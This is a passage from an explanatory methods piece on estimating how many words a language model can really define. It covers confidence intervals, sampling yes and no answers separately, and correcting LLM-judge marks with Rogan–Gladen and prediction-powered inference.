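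The small sample matters more than the choice of reading. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For an error rate *e* in a sample of *n*, the Wilson interval is

(*e* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. For five errors in 100, it runs from about 2% to 11%.

| Reading of the check | Error rate among yeses | 95% interval | Known share if *m* = 0 |
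|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors in 100 yeses | 5% | 2 to 11% | 76% (71 to 78%) |
| 5 errors in about 80 yeses | 6% | 3 to 14% | 75% (69 to 78%) |

The more familiar formula, *e* ± *z*√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), is unreliable when errors are rare. If a marker found no errors in 100 definitions, this formula would give an error rate of zero with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval would run from zero to 3.7%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data in samples of 15 to 100. Arawjo advises against the popular bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly all the small samples.

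### Why the noes need checking too

The intervals in the table allow for chance in the sample of yeses, but they depend entirely on the assumption that *m* is zero. The original count is exactly right when the two kinds of error cancel out, which happens when

*m* = *Y*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *Y*)

With *Y* at 0.80 and *p* at 0.95, that is 0.04/0.20, or 0.20. So the original 80% was correct if ChatGPT could have defined a fifth of the words it answered no for, and too low if it could have defined more. Even ignoring sampling error, checking the yeses shows only that the known share was between 76% (if *m* is 0) and 96% (if *m* is 1).

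An *m* of 0.20 is quite possible, since Gemma-7b had exactly that value in the study by Conde and colleagues. For Mixtral-8x7b, *m* was at least 0.65, because no split of its yeses and noes with a lower *m* fits both its 66 correct definitions and its 38% accuracy. Both models were weaker than ChatGPT and answered a differently worded question, so we can't infer ChatGPT's *m* from them, but their results make zero a poor default.

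Studies of people can have the same gap. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery*, compared what 203 students said they could do with what they could show in an oral exam. When a student reported mastering one of the course's 60 programming tasks, a teaching assistant ran the code and asked a question about it. Nobody examined the tasks that students did not report.

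The students reported 11,093 tasks, demonstrated 10,885 of them (98.1%) and failed to demonstrate the other 208. The 98.1% doesn't account for the 1,087 tasks they left unreported. If they could have demonstrated 208 of those, about 19%, the total they reported would have been correct, and if they could have demonstrated more, it would have been too low. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call their design one-sided.

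The students probably left few such tasks unreported, because each task earned points towards their grade. We can't assume the same of a language model, since Mixtral gave many false noes. The 98.1% may be too high. Students could retake the exam for a task until they passed, and if some of the 12 examiners were lenient, fewer students would have passed under a common standard. A lenient judge model inflates *p* in the same way.

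### Sampling yeses and noes separately

A random sample of the whole list may contain too few noes to estimate *m*. If a model says yes to 95% of the words, a sample of 100 will include only about five noes. It is better to draw one sample from the yeses and another from the noes.

Suppose a model says yes to 80% of a dictionary. A marker checks 200 yeses, of which 190 pass, and 100 noes, of which ten pass. The known share is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78. If *n*₁ is the number of yeses checked and *n*₂ the number of noes, the margin of error is roughly

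1.96 × √(*Y*²·*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *Y*)²·*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₂)

which comes to 2.7 percentage points here, for an interval of about 75 to 81%.

If the evaluator had skipped the yes/no question and marked definitions of 300 random words, the margin would have been about 4.7 points. Reducing it to 2.7 points this way would have taken about 900 marked definitions. Yes/no answers can therefore save a lot of marking even when their raw count is wrong, as long as the model passes much more often on words it said yes to than on words it said no to. Gemma's answers would have saved no marking because they were all the same.

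A spot check should oversample rare words. All 208 of the students' unsupported claims were about the last and hardest nine tasks (52 to 60), where an average of 17.6% of claims failed. Sharma and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on the tasks where claims are most likely to fail. They found the cut-off at task 52 by looking at the results, so another course might have a different one or none.

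An evaluator who oversamples rare words has to weight the results by each group's share of the yeses. Suppose common words make up 75% of a model's yeses and have an error rate of 1%, while rare words make up 25% and have an error rate of 17%. The overall error rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 17%, or 5%. If the evaluator checked 200 of each and pooled them without weighting, the estimate would be 9%. Weighting the same 400 definitions gives 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for 400 yeses drawn at random. Checking only rare words would be a mistake, because models can fail on common ones too, as most of the models in the Spanish study did with *minuto*.

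### How many definitions to mark

To estimate an error rate *e* to within a margin *d*, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*)/*d*²

definitions. For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of two points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004, or about 456 yeses. A margin of one point would take four times as many, about 1,825. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so 456 would do for a list of 10,000 words or a million.

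An error in *p* affects the known share in proportion to the share of yeses, and an error in *m* in proportion to the share of noes. With *Y* at 0.80, two points of uncertainty in *p* become 1.6 points in the known share. An eight-point uncertainty in *m* has the same effect, because noes are only a fifth of the list. If *m* is around 0.20, estimating it to within eight points requires checking about 96 noes. Checking 456 yeses and 96 noes would give the known share to within about 2.3 points.

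### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a judge model marks the definitions, *p* and *m* will include its mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true share of right answers is *t*, the judge will pass a share

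*J* = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

and solving this for *t* gives

*t* = (*J* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's definitions, and a check against human marks shows that the judge accepts 98% of the right ones and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. Then *t*, the share of definitions that are right, is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60/0.68, or about 88%.

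That is a small change, because most of the definitions were right and the judge rarely rejects a right one. The correction is much larger for the "no" answers. If the same judge passed 35% of the definitions of words the model had denied knowing, the formula would give 0.05/0.68, or about 7%. Most of the definitions it passed would be wrong. With *Y* at 0.80, the known share would be 79% using the judge's raw marks and 72% after correction.

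A judge with these error rates overestimates the share of right answers when the true share is below about 94%, and underestimates it above that. A high rate of agreement with people does not rule out such a bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the true marks 95% of the time can still give an overall score up to five points too high or too low. It could therefore rank two models in the wrong order if they are less than ten points apart.

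### When Rogan–Gladen makes things worse

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any error in the numerator. In the example, the divisor is 0.68, so a two-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of about three points in the result. If the divisor were 0.10, the same error would become 20 points.

This can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based only on the human marks that the evaluator collected to test the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate before the correction can be more precise than the human marks alone, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. It must be more accurate still when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A judge with 95% accuracy helps only if the true share of right answers is between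 about 6% and 94%, which would just exclude the 95% pass rate in the ChatGPT check.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough to improve on using human marks alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Judges are more likely to be accurate enough when comparing a definition with a dictionary entry, because that is usually easier than predicting which reply a person will prefer.

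### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a small set that a person has also marked. If the judge passes 90% of the large set, and in a sample of 200 definitions it passes 180 while a person passes 176, the judge's pass rate is two percentage points too high and the corrected estimate is 88%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less informative, so a useless judge has almost no effect on the estimate.

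For right-or-wrong marks, the best version of PPI++ is equivalent, in large samples, to a formula much like the one for correcting yeses:

right share = *J*·*a* + (1 − *J*)·*b*

Here *a* is the share of judge-accepted answers that a person would also accept, and *b* is the share of judge-rejected answers that a person would accept. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that no standard method can be more precise than this correction in large samples. They also prove that even the basic version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

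The next table applies their variance formulas to the judge in the example. The judge marks 1,000 definitions alone, and the judge and a person both mark another 200, drawn at random from the same answers.

| Method | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| The person's 200 marks alone | 4.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 3.7 points |
| PPI++ | 3.3 points |

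The gap is larger with weak judges. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge was right only 60% of the time. On Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about three times as wide.

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human marks a judge is worth. If a person marks *n* of *N* answers, the result is as precise as if the person had marked

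*n*/(1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

answers without a judge, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the person's. In the example, *r*² is 0.53 and the 200 human marks are worth 360. Arawjo suggests aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and not bothering with a judge below 0.2.

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half. This is a serious limit for a judge that relies on its own vocabulary. A judge with a dictionary entry may avoid this limit, because marking a definition against an entry is easier than writing a definition from memory.

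### Borrowing a judge's error rates

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still works when the share of right answers differs between the human-marked sample and the answers being scored, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation.

A vocabulary test can easily run into this problem. Suppose the evaluator has human marks only for definitions of words the model said yes to, where a person would confirm 96% of the judge's acceptances and overturn about 18% of its rejections. If the evaluator applied those rates to the noes, where the judge passed 35% of the definitions, the estimate for *m* would be 45%. Rogan–Gladen gives 7%, because few of the definitions for those words are right and only about a fifth of the judge's acceptances would be correct.

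But the judge may not have the same sensitivity and specificity on the noes, which will include more rare words. Its error rates may also differ between two models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw marks of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying Rogan–Gladen with the same error rates for both models widened this gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

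The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++, with separate human marks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead. However, it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of about 6 to 24 points that did not contain the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the judge did better and the two models were almost tied, PPI++ gave a difference close to zero. Using the same error rates for both models still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points.

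The safest plan is therefore to mark random samples of each model's yeses and noes by hand and apply PPI++ to each group separately. Rogan–Gladen is a fallback for when the human marks come from a different mix of answers and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates carry over. When a judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable figure.

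### What an evaluation report should state

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for studies that use judge models. Adapted to a vocabulary count, they suggest that a report should give:

- the model's version, the word list, and the exact wording of the yes/no question and the follow-up
- the raw share of yeses, and *p* and *m* separately, with the number of definitions behind each
- how the evaluator chose the sample, including any oversampling and the weights that correct for it
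- the marking rule, the reference definitions, who marked the sample by hand and how often markers disagreed
- the judge's version and prompt, if there was a judge, and its sensitivity and specificity on each model's answers, with intervals
- whether the evaluator adjusted the judge's prompt using the same answers that later measured its errors, which would make the judge look better than it is
- the method of correction, the corrected estimate, and which sources of uncertainty its interval covers

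Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks for each model or condition and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. Even 30 may be too few to measure specificity. If 95% of a model's definitions are right, a random sample of 30 will contain one or two wrong ones on average.

An evaluator who has checked only the yeses can still publish a useful figure, but it is a minimum. In the ChatGPT example, the accurate wording would be "at least about 75%" rather than "about 75%", with the sampling error stated.
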